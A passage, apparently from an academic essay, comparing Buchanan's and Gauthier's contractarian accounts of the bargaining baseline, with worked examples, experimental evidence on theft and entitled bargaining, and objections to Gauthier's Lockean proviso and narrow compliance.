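All ten players had the same abilities, whereas Buchanan's theory is meant to apply to unequal people. Duffy and Kim describe an earlier experiment by Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in which pairs with unequal resources divided their effort between producing and fighting over the product. Under some conditions their incomes were less unequal than their starting resources, a result economists call the paradox of power. Ann's advantage in fighting shrank similarly in the model of her war with Ben.

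### Do people steal whenever it pays?

Bush's model assumed that they do. Campos-Ortiz, Putterman and colleagues (2012), in *Security of Property as a Public Good*, tested the assumption with 555 people in Austria, Mexico, Mongolia, South Korea and the United States. They played in groups of five for 24 periods. In each period they divided ten tokens of effort among production, theft and protecting what they had. Purely selfish players would put three tokens into production and seven into theft, and each would end up with 39 units of wealth per period, compared with the 70 each could have if nobody stole.

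People stole less than half as much as the theory predicts. In countries where trust is higher, more of them began by not stealing at all, but this restraint did not last in any of the five countries. The natural distribution in Buchanan's theory therefore lies somewhere between all-out conflict and mutual respect. Where it lies seems to depend partly on what people expect of each other, so a theorist cannot calculate it from strength and skill alone.

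Campos-Ortiz and colleagues then gave some groups a common protection fund. Voluntary contributions helped only slightly. Production rose substantially only when a majority could vote for a tax that bound everyone. This supports Buchanan's view that people need enforcement, but his contract requires everyone's consent, whereas a majority vote can bind holdouts without theirs.

Other experiments found that people can sometimes manage without enforcement. In *Trust and Communication in a Property Rights Dilemma*, Ahn, Balafoutas and colleagues (2016) found that most people in a similar game stole far less when they could write freely to each other. *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property* reports that some groups came to respect property on their own while trading, and that giving people private means of protection tended to make things worse. Yet Smith and colleagues found no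 gain from chat when they compared their sessions without groups to Powell and Wilson's. So communication can help, but it does not reliably end conflict.

### Earned and unearned bargaining positions

A separate question is how far people's disagreement payoffs determine the division they negotiate, and whether it matters how they got those payoffs, a factor the formal theory leaves out.

In a 1982 experiment, Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer had pairs of students bargain face to face over $14. A coin flip made one student in each pair the controller, who could take $12 and leave the other with nothing if they failed to agree. The disagreement point was therefore (12, 0) and the surplus was $2, so the Nash solution gives the controller $13 and the other student $1. *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues, 1991) reports that all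 12 pairs split the money equally, so each controller accepted $7 when refusing would have brought $12.

Hoffman and Spitzer (1985), in *Entitlements, Rights, and Fairness*, then varied how people became controllers. Some won a simple game and others a coin flip, and the experimenters told half of each group that they had "earned" the position. McAdams (1998), in a review of experiments in law and economics, gives the share of pairs that split the money nearly equally:

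- 61% when the experimenters said nothing about earning the position
- 50% when they told the winner of a coin flip that he had earned it
- 32% when they told the winner of the game that he had earned it

In the last case, controllers took $12.52 on average, close to the Nash prediction. But the experimenters' remark had a clearer effect than the contest, so some participants may have done what they thought the experimenters expected. Stakes and experience may also matter. McAdams reports that when Harrison and McKee (1985) raised the surplus from $1 to $2, equal or similarly generous divisions fell from 9 out of 15 to 1 out of 9.

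Hoffman and colleagues later looked for the same effect in the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide $10 and both get nothing if the other refuses. People who won the right to propose through a quiz offered less than people who got it at random, though the difference was small enough to be chance when the experimenters presented the game as a sale. The team also had people divide $10 with someone who could not refuse, and not even the experimenters could learn who gave what. About two thirds gave nothing. The equal splits in earlier experiments may therefore partly reflect a wish to look fair.

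*The Entitlement Effect in the Ultimatum Game* (Demiral and Möllerström, 2020) reports three experiments with more than 1,250 people, all of which failed to reproduce the ultimatum result. The game is also a poor test of which baseline to choose, because both players still have nothing if they disagree, even though the quiz winner has earned the right to go first.

Feltovich (2019), in *Is earned bargaining power more fully exploited?*, came closer by having people earn their disagreement payoffs. They responded more strongly to differences in these payoffs than people who did the same task but received theirs at random. *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining* (2002) similarly found that claims people had acquired in the past affected their opening offers, their concessions and whether they reached agreement, independently of their legal rights.

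Even so, disagreement payoffs influence people less than the theory implies. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) assigned the payoffs at random in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* and found that people responded about half as much as predicted. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) found that people still responded less than predicted when they had earned their payoffs.

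In theory, Ann's lead after the conquest gives her 3.5 goods more than an equal share. If she and Ben respond half as strongly, as in the first of these results, she gets only 1.75 extra, so the division changes from (12.5, 5.5) to (10.75, 7.25). Ben would then have more than the 6 goods he could make if they had never met. This matters to anyone who uses the Nash solution to predict a division, but someone who uses it to justify one can answer that people are often too generous or too timid in pressing their claims.

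### Do people accept holdings won by force?

A direct test would compare bargainers who had seized their disagreement payoffs with others who had earned the same amounts or received them by chance. Ku and Salmon (2013) did something similar in *Procedural fairness and the tolerance for income inequality*, making some people rich and others poor in several ways, one of which rewarded uncooperative behaviour. But the experimenters assigned the positions, and participants were asked only whether they would approve changes that left nobody worse off, so they did not bargain over anything they had taken.

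Smith and colleagues' chat records are more revealing, although they come from very few groups. In the most efficient session, people stopped fighting early and then argued about who should have what. One participant worried that the person who had proposed the truce was earning more than the others. Another defended him, saying he had answered more quiz questions correctly. Somebody suggested equal shares, but others objected that it was hard to tell who owed what, since everyone had stolen from everyone. They agreed to "give back whatever you stole" and spent the rest of the session transferring units.

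These people accepted inequality that came from the quiz but wanted to reverse inequality that came from theft. They behaved somewhat as Gauthier thinks rational people should. He holds that rational people will keep only agreements that are fair and start from a non-coercive position, a disposition he calls narrow compliance. Smith and colleagues had allowed transfers partly because of Buchanan's argument that redistribution may have to come before property. But in Buchanan's example the producer pays the thief, whereas in this session the thieves paid their victims.

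Smith and colleagues describe no such repayment in the other three groups that made peace. In one of them, a well-organised team plundered the other players for half the session. Its leader then invited the victims to join an "alliance", and all of them eventually joined. This resembles the contract that Ann offers Ben after the conquest, and the victims had the same reason as Ben to accept. Their consent is poor evidence that they thought the winners deserved their gains. The experimenters had banned threats and side payments from the chat, so participants could not openly demand the payment for peace that Buchanan expects people to demand.

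Even the group that gave everything back did not undo all the effects of the fighting. Units used for attack or defence had earned nothing, and nobody was compensated for those lost earnings. In Ann and Ben's war the entire loss was of this kind, so a theory meant to remove the effects of force must take into account how each person would have fared without the other's interference.

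## What does Gauthier's Lockean proviso forbid?

David Gauthier removes the effects of force by comparing how each of two people fares in the other's presence to how each would fare if the other were absent. He calls his rule the Lockean proviso, after a condition John Locke placed on acquiring property, though the proviso has changed a good deal since Locke.

### From Locke to Gauthier

In his *Second Treatise* of 1689, Locke explains how parts of a world that God gave to everyone in common can become private. People own their labour, so someone who gathers acorns or ploughs a field mixes his labour with it and acquires it. Locke adds that there must be "enough, and as good, left in common for others." In a country with plenty of empty land, a man who fences off a field takes nothing from his neighbour, who can fence off another just like it.

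In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) takes Locke's proviso to be meant to ensure that nobody ends up worse off. When others appropriate things, people can lose the chance to acquire something themselves, or they can lose the use of something they used freely before. A proviso that ruled out both losses would invalidate almost all property. Once land has run out, the last person, Z, finds nothing to claim, so Y wronged Z by taking the last plot. But then X wronged Y by leaving nothing that Y could rightly take, and the same argument applies to each earlier owner, back to the first, A. Nozick therefore adopts a weaker proviso, which covers only the loss of use.

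Nozick's proviso limits how people acquire unowned things. In chapter 7 of *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier extends it to everything people do to each other before they have an agreement. Torek (1994) writes in *Liberties, Not Rights* that the proviso defines morality among people who have not yet made a social contract.

Applied that widely, a flat ban on making others worse off would demand too much. Suppose that Ann and Ben are in the sea with a plank that can hold only one of them. Whoever takes it makes the other worse off, so a flat ban would require each to leave it to the other. Gauthier's proviso therefore makes an exception: people may leave others worse off if they have no other way to avoid a loss of their own. Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, sets out the resulting duties in order:

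1. Improve your own situation, or at least keep it from getting worse, without making anyone else worse off.
2. If that is impossible, protect your own situation in the way that harms others least.
3. If you are bound to lose whatever you do, you may keep your own loss as small as possible.

The second duty requires only that Ann choose the least harmful of the options that fully protect her. She need not accept a small loss to spare Ben a large one. If flooding his field is the only way to save a basket of her grain, she may flood it. Hubin and Lambeth (1988), in *Providing for Rights*, think that an adequate rule would require some proportion between the two losses.

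Gauthier also gives a shorter version, on which most of his later argument relies, which "prohibits bettering one's situation through interaction that worsens the situation of another." He treats the two versions as equivalent, but they don't always forbid the same acts. Suppose Ann could dump her rubbish on her own land as easily as on Ben's. The first version requires her to use her own land, but the second allows her to use Ben's if she gains nothing from his being there. Hubin and Lambeth consider the first version misleading for this reason.

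### The absence test

"Better" and "worse" need a point of comparison, and Gauthier uses the other person's absence. Write u for a person's expected utility, and suppose that Ann does x. She violates the shorter version of the proviso only if two things are true:

u(Ben, given x) < u(Ben, if Ann were absent)

u(Ann, given x) > u(Ann, if Ben were absent)

The first line means that Ann has made Ben worse off, and the second that she has gained from his presence. Four cases on a river show how the conditions combine:

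| What Ann does | Is Ben worse off than without Ann? | Is Ann better off than without Ben? | Does she violate the proviso? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dumps waste upstream and kills Ben's fish | Yes | No | No |
| Learns a better way to fish by watching Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Takes fish from Ben's nets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Walks past when Ben falls in | No | No | No |

In the first case, which is Gauthier's own, people live by fishing along a river, and one of them dumps waste in it, killing many of the fish downstream. The polluter harms the people below him, but he would have dumped the same waste if nobody lived there, so he gains nothing from them. Gauthier wants to rule out taking advantage of people, and he thinks this polluter has not done so.

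The last case follows from his distinction between making someone's situation worse and failing to improve it. If Ann had never been there, Ben would still have drowned. Someone's official role can change the comparison. Uzan-Milofsky gives the example of a tax inspector who is never at his desk. The taxpayer needs whoever is handling her file, so the inspector makes her worse off by staying away.

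It is less clear how long an absence we should imagine. Hubin and Lambeth point out that children would not exist without their parents, so if "absent" means "never born", parents could treat a child terribly without making it worse off. If it means "away for the moment", the test rules out too much. For example, two people who have helped each other for years may compete for the same object. The loser would have had it if the winner had been away that day, and the winner may gain in reputation from having beaten someone, so by this test the winner has violated the proviso.

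Hubin and Lambeth's other difficulty concerns a slave owner whose only neighbour is an even crueller slave owner. If the first man were absent, the second would own his slaves. They are therefore better off than they would be in his absence, and he passes the test. Similarly, Ann could defend her conquest of Ben, which leaves him with 1 good, by pointing to a warlord in the next valley who would have left him with half a good. Gauthier can avoid this result by comparing Ben's position with one in which nobody interferes with him, where he would have 6 goods. Gauthier sometimes describes the comparison in a way that fits this. *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009), a blog post on the book, quotes a passage in which he writes that nobody should start the bargain worse off than with "no interaction" at all.

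The test can also condemn acts that most people would permit. A bounty hunter, for example, earns a fee by catching an offender who would have been better off if the hunter had never existed. Hubin and Lambeth conclude that the proviso works only as part of an ideal theory, which describes what people owe each other when everyone obeys the rules. We can't use it to decide how to treat those who break them. This limit matters less for a baseline, because Gauthier wants to know what people would have brought to the bargain if nobody had taken advantage of anybody.

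### Four steps to rights

In Hobbes's state of nature, people may do anything to anyone, and nobody has a right to be left alone. Gauthier uses the proviso to turn that condition into one where people have rights over themselves and their property. He does this by finding acts that a person may do and that others would violate the proviso by interfering with.

Gauthier begins with people's physical and mental powers. If Ben were absent, Ann could still use her own arms, but she could not use his. She therefore takes no advantage of him by using hers. If she forces him to work for her, she gains from his presence, and he loses the use of his arms while he works. Gauthier concludes that each has an exclusive right to their own powers. Locke had taken this right for granted or defended it on theological grounds. Hubin and Lambeth reject Gauthier's derivation of it, but they regard the attempt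 as a significant contribution to the theory of natural rights.

The second step extends this protection to the effects of labour. Suppose Ann grows grain to eat. Even if Ben wanted to farm the same plot, Gauthier treats his loss as incidental, because Ann would have farmed it in his absence too. If Ben takes the grain, he violates the proviso, because he benefits from her work and leaves her worse off than she would be without him.

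Ann does not yet own the grain in the usual sense, however. Ben may take it without her consent if he pays full compensation, which is enough to leave her no worse off than if he had not been there. If a sack of grain is worth 1 good to Ann and 3 to Ben, full compensation is 1 good, and Ben keeps the whole gain of 2. If he needed her consent, he would have to pay market compensation, the price at which she would agree to sell. She could hold out for anything up to 3, and an equal split of the gain would set the price at 2. Ben owes nothing for grain that she would have let rot. At this stage, Ann's right protects her against loss but gives her no share of what others can gain from her work.

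In his third step, Gauthier returns to the river example. He excuses the polluter only while the two people have no other dealings. Once they regard each other as possible partners, each must answer for the costs they impose on the other. Suppose Ann and Ben would each have 6 goods if the river were clean and removing waste took nothing. If Ann dumps her waste, she still has 6 goods but Ben has only 3. Carting it away would use up 2 of her goods. If she may dump freely, Ben would pay her to cart it instead. If they split the gain equally, he would pay 2.5 goods, leaving her with 6.5 and him with 3.5. Under Gauthier's third step, Ann must bear the cost of carting herself, so she has 4 and Ben has 6. If dumping did only 1 good's worth of damage, she could go on dumping but would owe Ben 1 good.

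Both arrangements avoid waste, since carting involves a smaller loss than the damage. They differ only in who bears that loss, and the absence test alone does not establish that Ann should, because without Ben she could use the river and keep all 6 of her goods. Gauthier holds that she should because, once the two deal with each other, the loss she has shifted to Ben becomes an advantage over him. Unlike the ban on theft from Ben's nets, liability for pollution thus depends on the prospect of cooperation.

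### Eve's island

The last step introduces exclusive property. Gauthier imagines several families who use an island in common. Eve, the head of one family, wants part of it for her family alone. On his account, she has an exclusive right to the land if she would not violate the proviso by enclosing it and others would violate the proviso by interfering with her.

Eve expects to gain, because people who know they will keep the harvest can plan and farm intensively. The others need not lose, since Eve gives up her claim to the rest of the island in return. Suppose ten families share 100 hectares of equally good land, or 10 hectares each. If Eve's family can live well on 5 hectares, the other nine have 95, or about 10.6 each. She could take up to 10 hectares without leaving the others less land per family than they started with. They may also be able to trade with her for things they could not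 produce themselves.

If someone now restored common use, the benefits of Eve's secure tenure would disappear and most people would be worse off. If someone seized the land for himself, he would gain directly at her expense. Gauthier concludes that both kinds of interference violate the proviso, so Eve has an exclusive right to the land. Others must obtain her produce on terms she accepts, and market compensation replaces full compensation.

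Gauthier changes the point of comparison during this argument. He now compares the other families' situation with common use, which he calls the base point "set by the terms of the problem." If Eve's family had never lived there, the other nine would have had about 11.1 hectares each, more than they have after the enclosure. He accepts this change because he wants each stage to leave people with at least what they could expect from the stage before. Torek disputes the step from the proviso to property. *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else*, a recent book chapter, also compares people's situation with a world without the appropriator's claims, and concludes that nobody has ever appropriated any natural resources.

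### Ann and Ben without force

Ann and Ben can each make 6 goods alone, so each would have 6 in the other's absence. The conquest fails the test because it leaves Ann with more than that (8) and Ben with less (1).

The war is a less simple case because, in Buchanan's natural distribution of (4, 2), Ann and Ben both have less than they would have alone, so neither has gained from the other's presence. Once the war is under way, each can also say that fighting is necessary to avoid a greater loss, since if only one of them stopped, that one would end up with nothing. Starting the war, however, does violate the proviso. When Ann raids a peaceful Ben and takes all 11 goods, she has 5 more than she would have without him, and he has 6 fewer than he would have without her. If both obey the proviso, neither attacks first, and they stay at (6, 6).

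Gauthier's bargain starts from the hypothetical baseline of what Ann and Ben would have had if the conquest had never happened. Ann could not restore this baseline by giving goods back, because only 9 goods exist after the conquest. To bring Ben up to 6, she would have to hand over 5 and keep 3, although she gained only 2 by conquering him. From the hypothetical baseline, an equal split of the joint project gives each of them 9.

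The figures also depend on there being enough land. Suppose instead that each could make 8 goods alone on the island but only 6 when both farm it. They can't both have 8, so no baseline could give each what they would have without the other. Gauthier would still start from (6, 6), because each is merely using their own powers and the resulting loss to the other is incidental.

### Talents and luck

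The proviso removes what Ann gains by fighting but leaves other inequalities in place. In the earlier variation where Ann produces badly but fights well, Buchanan's baseline is (3, 0.75), while Gauthier's is (1.5, 6), which is what each could make alone. If the joint project still adds 6 goods, the total is 13.5. Splitting the surplus equally gives Ann 4.5 and Ben 9 from Gauthier's baseline, but about 7.9 and 5.6 from Buchanan's. A ban on predation therefore helps whoever produces well, which here makes the division more unequal.

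Gauthier imagines sixteen Robinson Crusoes, each alone on an island, one for every combination of clever or stupid, strong or weak, energetic or lazy, and a well or poorly supplied island. The stupid, weak and lazy Crusoe on a poorly supplied island has done nothing to deserve at least his weakness and his island. But nobody else caused his bad luck, and Gauthier holds that the others owe him nothing. He regards compulsory transfers between them as a way for some people to live off others.

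Uzan-Milofsky asks why someone with a natural talent for predation should have to give it up. If Ben may keep the benefits of a talent for farming that he did nothing to earn, it seems arbitrary to deny Ann the benefits of a talent for fighting. Gauthier can answer with the absence test. Ben could feed himself by farming on an empty island, but Ann gains nothing from fighting unless there is someone to rob. This explains why Gauthier treats the two talents differently, but it will persuade only those who already think that what people could do alone should count.

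Lehning reports that Rawls saw no point in estimating how much better off people are than they would be if they had never belonged to society, and then adjusting their shares accordingly. Gauthier needs that estimate because in his theory people bargain only over what cooperation adds.

### How Gauthier divides the surplus

His rule for that bargain is minimax relative concession. Each person first claims the most they could get from the agreement without leaving anyone else below the baseline. Nobody may claim part of a surplus that they did not help to produce. The claims are usually incompatible, so people then have to give something up. A person's relative concession is

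(claim − outcome) / (claim − baseline),

which is 0 for someone who gets everything they claimed and 1 for someone who gains nothing from the agreement. The bargainers choose the outcome at which the largest of these fractions is as small as possible.

Gauthier takes the reasoning from the economist Frederik Zeuthen, who held that the bargainer with the smaller relative concession to make should give way. Each relative concession is a ratio between amounts of one person's utility, so the rule doesn't require comparing Ann's utility with Ben's. With two people, the rule gives the same division as Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution.

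From the baseline of (6, 6), Ann and Ben can each claim 12 of the 18 goods, since the other must keep at least 6. At (9, 9), each has given up 3 out of a possible 6, a relative concession of one half. The rule applies in the same way after the conquest, when the baseline is (8, 1). Ann can then claim 17 and Ben 10, and at (12.5, 5.5) each has given up 4.5 out of a possible 9, again one half.

The baseline therefore affects the rule in two ways. Ann's disagreement payoff is in the denominator of her fraction, and Ben's disagreement payoff limits how much she can claim. Uzan-Milofsky quotes Gauthier as saying that a fair procedure "would simply transmit the partiality from the initial position" to the result. Without the proviso, equal concessions would preserve whatever Ann had seized.

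The bargaining rule makes no difference for Ann and Ben, but it can matter when people value an agreement in less simple ways. Uzan-Milofsky mentions the philosopher Richard Braithwaite's case of two musicians in neighbouring flats who disturb each other. Luke plays the piano and Matthew the trumpet. Luke's payoff is 7 if only he plays, 4 if only Matthew plays, 2 if neither does and 1 if both do. Matthew's payoff is 10 if only he plays, 3 if only Luke plays, 2 if both do and 1 if neither does. They can agree to divide the evenings, and according to Uzan-Milofsky, Matthew would play 93% of the time under the Nash formula and 56% under Gauthier's rule.

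Much of that difference comes from the baseline. If silence is the baseline and Matthew plays a fraction t of the evenings, Luke's relative concession is 3t/5 and Matthew's is 7(1 − t)/9. These are equal when t is about 0.56. The 93%, however, assumes that both will play every evening if they fail to agree. Working out all four combinations gives Matthew these shares of the evenings:

| Baseline (Luke, Matthew) | Nash solution | Minimax relative concession |
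|---|---|---|
| Both play (1, 2) | 93% | 64% |
| Neither plays (2, 1) | 69% | 56% |

Matthew minds noise less than silence, so under either rule he does better if failing to agree leads to noise. The proviso does not clearly support either baseline. If each lived alone and played every evening, Luke could have 7 and Matthew 10, so neither gains from having a neighbour when both play. By the reasoning that excused the upstream polluter, both may keep playing, which favours Matthew. But they are about to make an agreement, and under Gauthier's third step each must then take responsibility for the noise he inflicts on the other, which is a reason to start from silence instead.

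## Why would a self-interested person accept the proviso?

Ann has no obvious reason to accept Gauthier's baseline. If she and Ben bargain from the outcome of their war, which leaves her with 4 goods and him with 2, they settle on (10, 8). If they bargain from the proviso's baseline of (6, 6), they settle on (9, 9), so she gets 1 good less. Gauthier does not want to rely on her kindness, so he argues that she should accept (9, 9) because Ben would not keep to (10, 8) once the fighting had stopped.

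### Keeping a bargain without an enforcer

Buchanan's parties appoint an enforcer, but Gauthier wants people to keep their agreements voluntarily, although they would often gain by cheating. For example, when Ann and Ben agreed to halve their fighting, Ann had 6 goods if she kept her promise and 6.4 if she broke it.

His solution is that people can change how they make decisions. A constrained maximiser keeps agreements with others who are disposed to keep theirs, even when she could gain by cheating. Gauthier thinks this disposition pays because people are "translucent", meaning that others have a fairly good chance of telling what sort of person they are dealing with. Suppose Ann plans to cheat, and Ben notices with probability p and refuses to disarm, which leaves her with 4 goods. Her expected payoff is

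4p + 6.4(1 − p) = 6.4 − 2.4p,

which is less than 6 if p is more than one sixth. Ben doesn't have to be a very good judge of character for honesty to pay.

This gives Ann a reason to be trustworthy. But Koons (1994) points out in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice* that this does not yet give her a reason to be fair, because someone could faithfully keep very unequal bargains. Gauthier calls people broadly compliant if they will keep any agreement that leaves them better off than no agreement. He holds that rational people are instead narrowly compliant, meaning that they refuse unfair or coerced agreements, and that they accept the proviso for this reason. He therefore has to explain why narrow compliance is the better disposition.

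### The masters and the slaves

Gauthier begins with a fable in which masters force their slaves to work. This burdens the masters, who have to maintain the means of coercion, and is worse for the slaves, who suffer from it. Both sides could gain if the masters gave up coercion and the slaves kept serving voluntarily, so they agree to this. But once the masters dismantle their means of coercion, the slaves stop serving, because they had agreed only under a power the masters no longer have.

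The masters correctly saw that the bargain would improve on slavery for everyone, but they mistakenly expected the slaves to keep it. The slaves had offered to serve in exchange for an end to the coercion, and once it ended, they got nothing in return for serving.

Gauthier calls this kind of payment an unproductive transfer, because it creates nothing new and the payer receives nothing in exchange. The (10, 8) deal includes such a payment. Peace lets Ann and Ben make 6 goods each, and an equal share of the joint project brings each of them to 9. Ben then gives Ann 1 good just so that she doesn't fight him. But Ann does not want to fight, since war would leave her with 4 goods and peace without the payment leaves her with 9. Ben therefore has a reason to keep the peace, carry on with the project and stop paying. In the (12.5, 5.5) deal that follows the conquest, the payment is 3.5 goods.

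Gauthier also thinks that people who make such payments invite more predation. If Ben will accept any agreement that is better for him than none, Ann can gain by first making him worse off without one. Conquering him raises her final share from 9 to 12.5. If he is known to be narrowly compliant, she can get no more than 9 from a deal with him, whatever she does beforehand, so she has less reason to attack.

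Gauthier doesn't deny that unfair arrangements can last, but he says that cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable and to depend on ideology, entrenched history or unequal technology. For instance, slaves might keep serving because they believe their masters are naturally superior. He regards such arrangements as departures from the equal rationality that his theory assumes.

### Can Ben afford to refuse?

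Suppose Ann offers (10, 8) during the war, and Ben demands (9, 9). If neither gives way, they stay at (4, 2). Ben is risking 6 goods to gain 1, so he should refuse only if the chance that Ann will give way is above 6/7. Ann risks 5 goods to gain 1 if she holds out for 10 instead of accepting 9. The table shows how confident each must be that the other will give way.

| Ann's offer | If they fail to agree | Ben should refuse if he is more confident than | Ann should hold out if she is more confident than |
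|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 8), during the war | (4, 2) | 86% | 83% |
| (12.5, 5.5), after the conquest | (8, 1) | 56% | 22% |

During the war, Ann and Ben are in nearly the same position. After the conquest, Ann has little reason to give in, because she has 8 goods without an agreement and would have only 9 under the fair one. Ben's refusal is therefore least likely to succeed when he would gain most from the proviso.

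A reputation for never accepting unfair terms would help Ben, since Ann would gain nothing by waiting for him to give in. But if people can choose their dispositions, Ann can also become someone who never takes less than 10. If Ben can see this, he does best to accept 8. If both adopt such dispositions, they stay at war. So the ability to commit oneself doesn't favour (9, 9) over (10, 8).

The fable adds a reason to treat the two demands differently, but only if a quarrel about terms doesn't restart the war. Suppose Ann and Ben have signed the (10, 8) deal and disarmed, and Ben stops making the extra payment. Ann can respond by leaving the joint project. If neither goes back to fighting, each has 6 goods, and a new bargain gives (9, 9). If the quarrel does restart the war, they return to (4, 2), and a new bargain gives (10, 8) again. Gauthier in effect claims that making peace changes the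 disagreement point.

He can say that trustworthy people would not go back to war over this. But Ann may see Ben as someone who has just broken his word, and constrained maximisers keep their word only with others who do the same. Peace may also break down for simpler reasons. In Powell and Wilson's experiment, fighting resumed seconds after the only unanimous pact.

If Ann foresees that Ben will stop paying, she may keep some weapons or hire an enforcer. The (10, 8) deal gives her 1 good more than the fair (9, 9) deal, so if enforcing it costs her more than 1 good, she does better with the fair one. The (12.5, 5.5) deal gives her 3.5 goods more than the fair one, so she could spend up to that much on enforcing it. Gauthier's argument is therefore strongest when the unfair advantage is small or force is expensive. The masters in the fable, for example, could have kept their slaves working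 if they had found a cheaper way to threaten them.

### Buchanan's reply

In "The Gauthier Enterprise" (1988), Buchanan replied to Gauthier that an independent life was never feasible for the slave. This reply also applies to the war. If Ben still can't count on being left alone with 6 goods after they make peace, he has little to gain by breaking the (10, 8) deal, because he can expect the same terms from any new deal.

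Gauthier can answer that independence becomes feasible once the masters have given up their power, unless they can easily get it back. So part of his dispute with Buchanan is about how easily people can return to force after giving it up.

Both men see fairness as a matter of mutual advantage. *Fairness as Mutual Advantage?* (1994), a comment on both of them, says that this tradition accepts only rules that are in every member's interest. It also describes a radical libertarianism on which people need not accept any constraints on their behaviour in advance. On that view, the proviso would bind Ann only if she gained from it.

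However, mutual advantage does not settle which baseline to use. Compared with war, both Ann and Ben gain from (10, 8) and from (9, 9). In the earlier variation where Ann fights well but produces badly, she has 3 goods in anarchy and would have 1.5 if each left the other alone, so without a joint project she would lose half of what she has by accepting peace on the proviso's terms. The requirement that everyone gain then conflicts with the proviso, unless we measure gains from the proviso's own baseline.

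### Leaving the refusing to others

So far Ben has been Ann's only potential victim. If there are many, each benefits when the others refuse unfair deals, because their refusals make predation less profitable. But whoever refuses loses the deal. The legal philosophers Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman argue that it is therefore almost never rational to be narrowly compliant. A broadly compliant person gets the same protection from others' refusals and can also trade with people who demand more than their share.

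Koons illustrates the objection with a three-person game. Each player is narrowly compliant, broadly compliant or "unjust", which here means trustworthy but willing to cooperate only for an unfairly large share. Both narrow and broad compliers count as "just". The table gives one player's payoff from being narrow or broad.

| The other two people | Payoff if narrow | Payoff if broad |
|---|---|---|
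| Both unjust | 0 | 1 |
| One unjust, one just | 2 | 3 |
| Both just | 5 | 5 |

Broad compliance never leaves a person worse off than narrow compliance, and sometimes leaves them better off. So if all three people are narrowly compliant, anyone who sees even a slight chance of meeting an unjust person should become broadly compliant. Someone else then gains by becoming unjust. Narrow compliance is like contributing voluntarily to a shared defence fund, which everyone wants to exist but would like others to pay for.

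Koons's solution is to punish those who don't contribute. People with what he calls recursively narrow compliance cooperate only if they get at least a fair share and everyone else involved has the same disposition. They refuse to deal with the unjust, with people who deal with the unjust, with people who deal with those people, and so on. When the other two are like this, someone who switches to broad compliance sees their payoff fall from 5 to 0.

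Peter Danielson suggested a milder version, in which people shun the broadly compliant but not those who still deal with them. Koons replies that the same problem would recur one level up. Ordinary narrow compliers would benefit from the shunning of broad compliers without taking part in it. Some people would switch to ordinary narrow compliance, then to broad compliance, and some would finally become unjust.

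The repair explains how fairness could last in a group where everyone already insists on it, but not how such a group could form. In Koons's revised game, a recursively narrow person grouped with two broad people gets 0, but would get 5 by being broad. A group in which everyone is recursively narrow is stable, but so is one in which two people are unjust and the third puts up with them.

The repair would also be harsh on victims. After the conquest, Ben might accept (12.5, 5.5) because he can't survive for long on 1 good. Other fair-minded people would then have to shun him for being willing to accept such terms. They could make an exception for people in desperate need, but predators could then profit by making people desperate.

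### More than one stable baseline

Recursively narrow people also need to agree on what counts as fair. Koons argues that nearly any standard would be stable if everyone adopted it, so choosing one is a coordination problem. In his example, two people each get nothing if they insist on different standards. If both adopt one standard, the first person gets 3 and the second gets 2, and the reverse if both adopt the other. Each therefore prefers a different standard but would rather accept the other person's than get nothing.

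People often solve such problems by choosing whatever stands out, and Koons notes that precedent often makes an option stand out. In Hume's example, the rowers of a boat fall into a rhythm by trial and error and then keep to it. A society may similarly keep its idea of fairness even if it would look arbitrary to an outsider. So even if Ann has good reason to follow her neighbours' standard, that standard need not be the proviso.

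Gauthier needs to show that the proviso would be the best standard to coordinate on. Koons considers the argument that basing shares on how people would do in conflict is wasteful, because it gives everyone a reason to prey on others and build up defences before bargaining. In his illustration, two people who use a Lockean baseline leave each other alone and get 3 each. With the outcome of conflict as the baseline, they would still get 3 each if both stayed peaceful, but a lone predator would get 4 and leave the other with 1. Both therefore become predators and get 2 each, so both would prefer the Lockean baseline.

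Koons answers that a baseline can reflect conflict without anyone having to fight. People could estimate how each would do in a state of nature from their natural strengths and weaknesses alone, ignoring weapons or training they had acquired. Ann and Ben could work out that they would end up at (4, 2), then agree on (10, 8) without fighting. Neither would have a reason to arm, because arming wouldn't change the estimate. If this is feasible, avoiding waste is not a reason to prefer (6, 6).

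This objection is serious because it preserves Ann's advantage while removing the drawback that was supposed to make it irrational. In practice, though, Ann would have to convince others that she is naturally dangerous, and the obvious way to do that is to fight someone. The laboratory experiments also suggest that such estimates would be unreliable, since identical rules and starting resources led to very different amounts of fighting. The proviso also requires an estimate of what each person could make without the other, but Ann and Ben could largely find that out by working separately.

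To single out the proviso, Gauthier also imagines an ideal actor who wants to do as well as possible for herself but doesn't know which person in society she is. She would forbid people to benefit themselves by making others worse off, since she might be one of those others. Lehning quotes Gauthier's claim that the proviso is the weakest constraint that makes interaction mutually beneficial and the strongest that leaves people free to pursue their own interests. This may show that the proviso is impartial, but Ann knows that she fights well. What she would choose if she didn't know this gives her no selfish reason to give up her advantage.

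Lehning objects that nobody in Gauthier's theory ever agrees to the starting position. He suggests that people should first agree on rights and only then bargain over the surplus. This would be a natural way for a contractarian to complete the theory, but the earlier agreement would need its own disagreement point. If that were the war between Ann and Ben, Ann's fighting ability would affect the rights they agreed on, and Gauthier would be back at Buchanan's baseline.

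### Coalitions

The weak may have more power when there are several of them. Koons describes a society of three in which one person is strong but unproductive and the other two are weak but productive. If the strong person demands so much that the others would be better off without her, they can join forces to confine or even kill her. She therefore has to accept their terms.

Koons thinks this limits what each person can claim but does not support the Lockean baseline. In his view, nobody can expect a share that leaves the others with less than they could get by cooperating among themselves. Gauthier adopted this limit in two later replies to critics. Koons adds that as a society grows, each person's claim approaches what he or she contributes to it, so the choice of baseline makes less difference. This assumes that each additional member contributes less than the one before.

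But coalitions can also produce unfair results without violence. In another of Koons's examples, three people choose between a scheme that gives each of them 2 and one that gives them 3, 3 and 1.5. If they bargain as individuals, Gauthier's rule selects the equal scheme. If the first two form a permanent bloc, they can get 1 each by cooperating without the third, which raises their baseline from 0 to 1. They can also claim up to 5 each, because the third person alone can produce nothing. The same rule then selects the unequal scheme.

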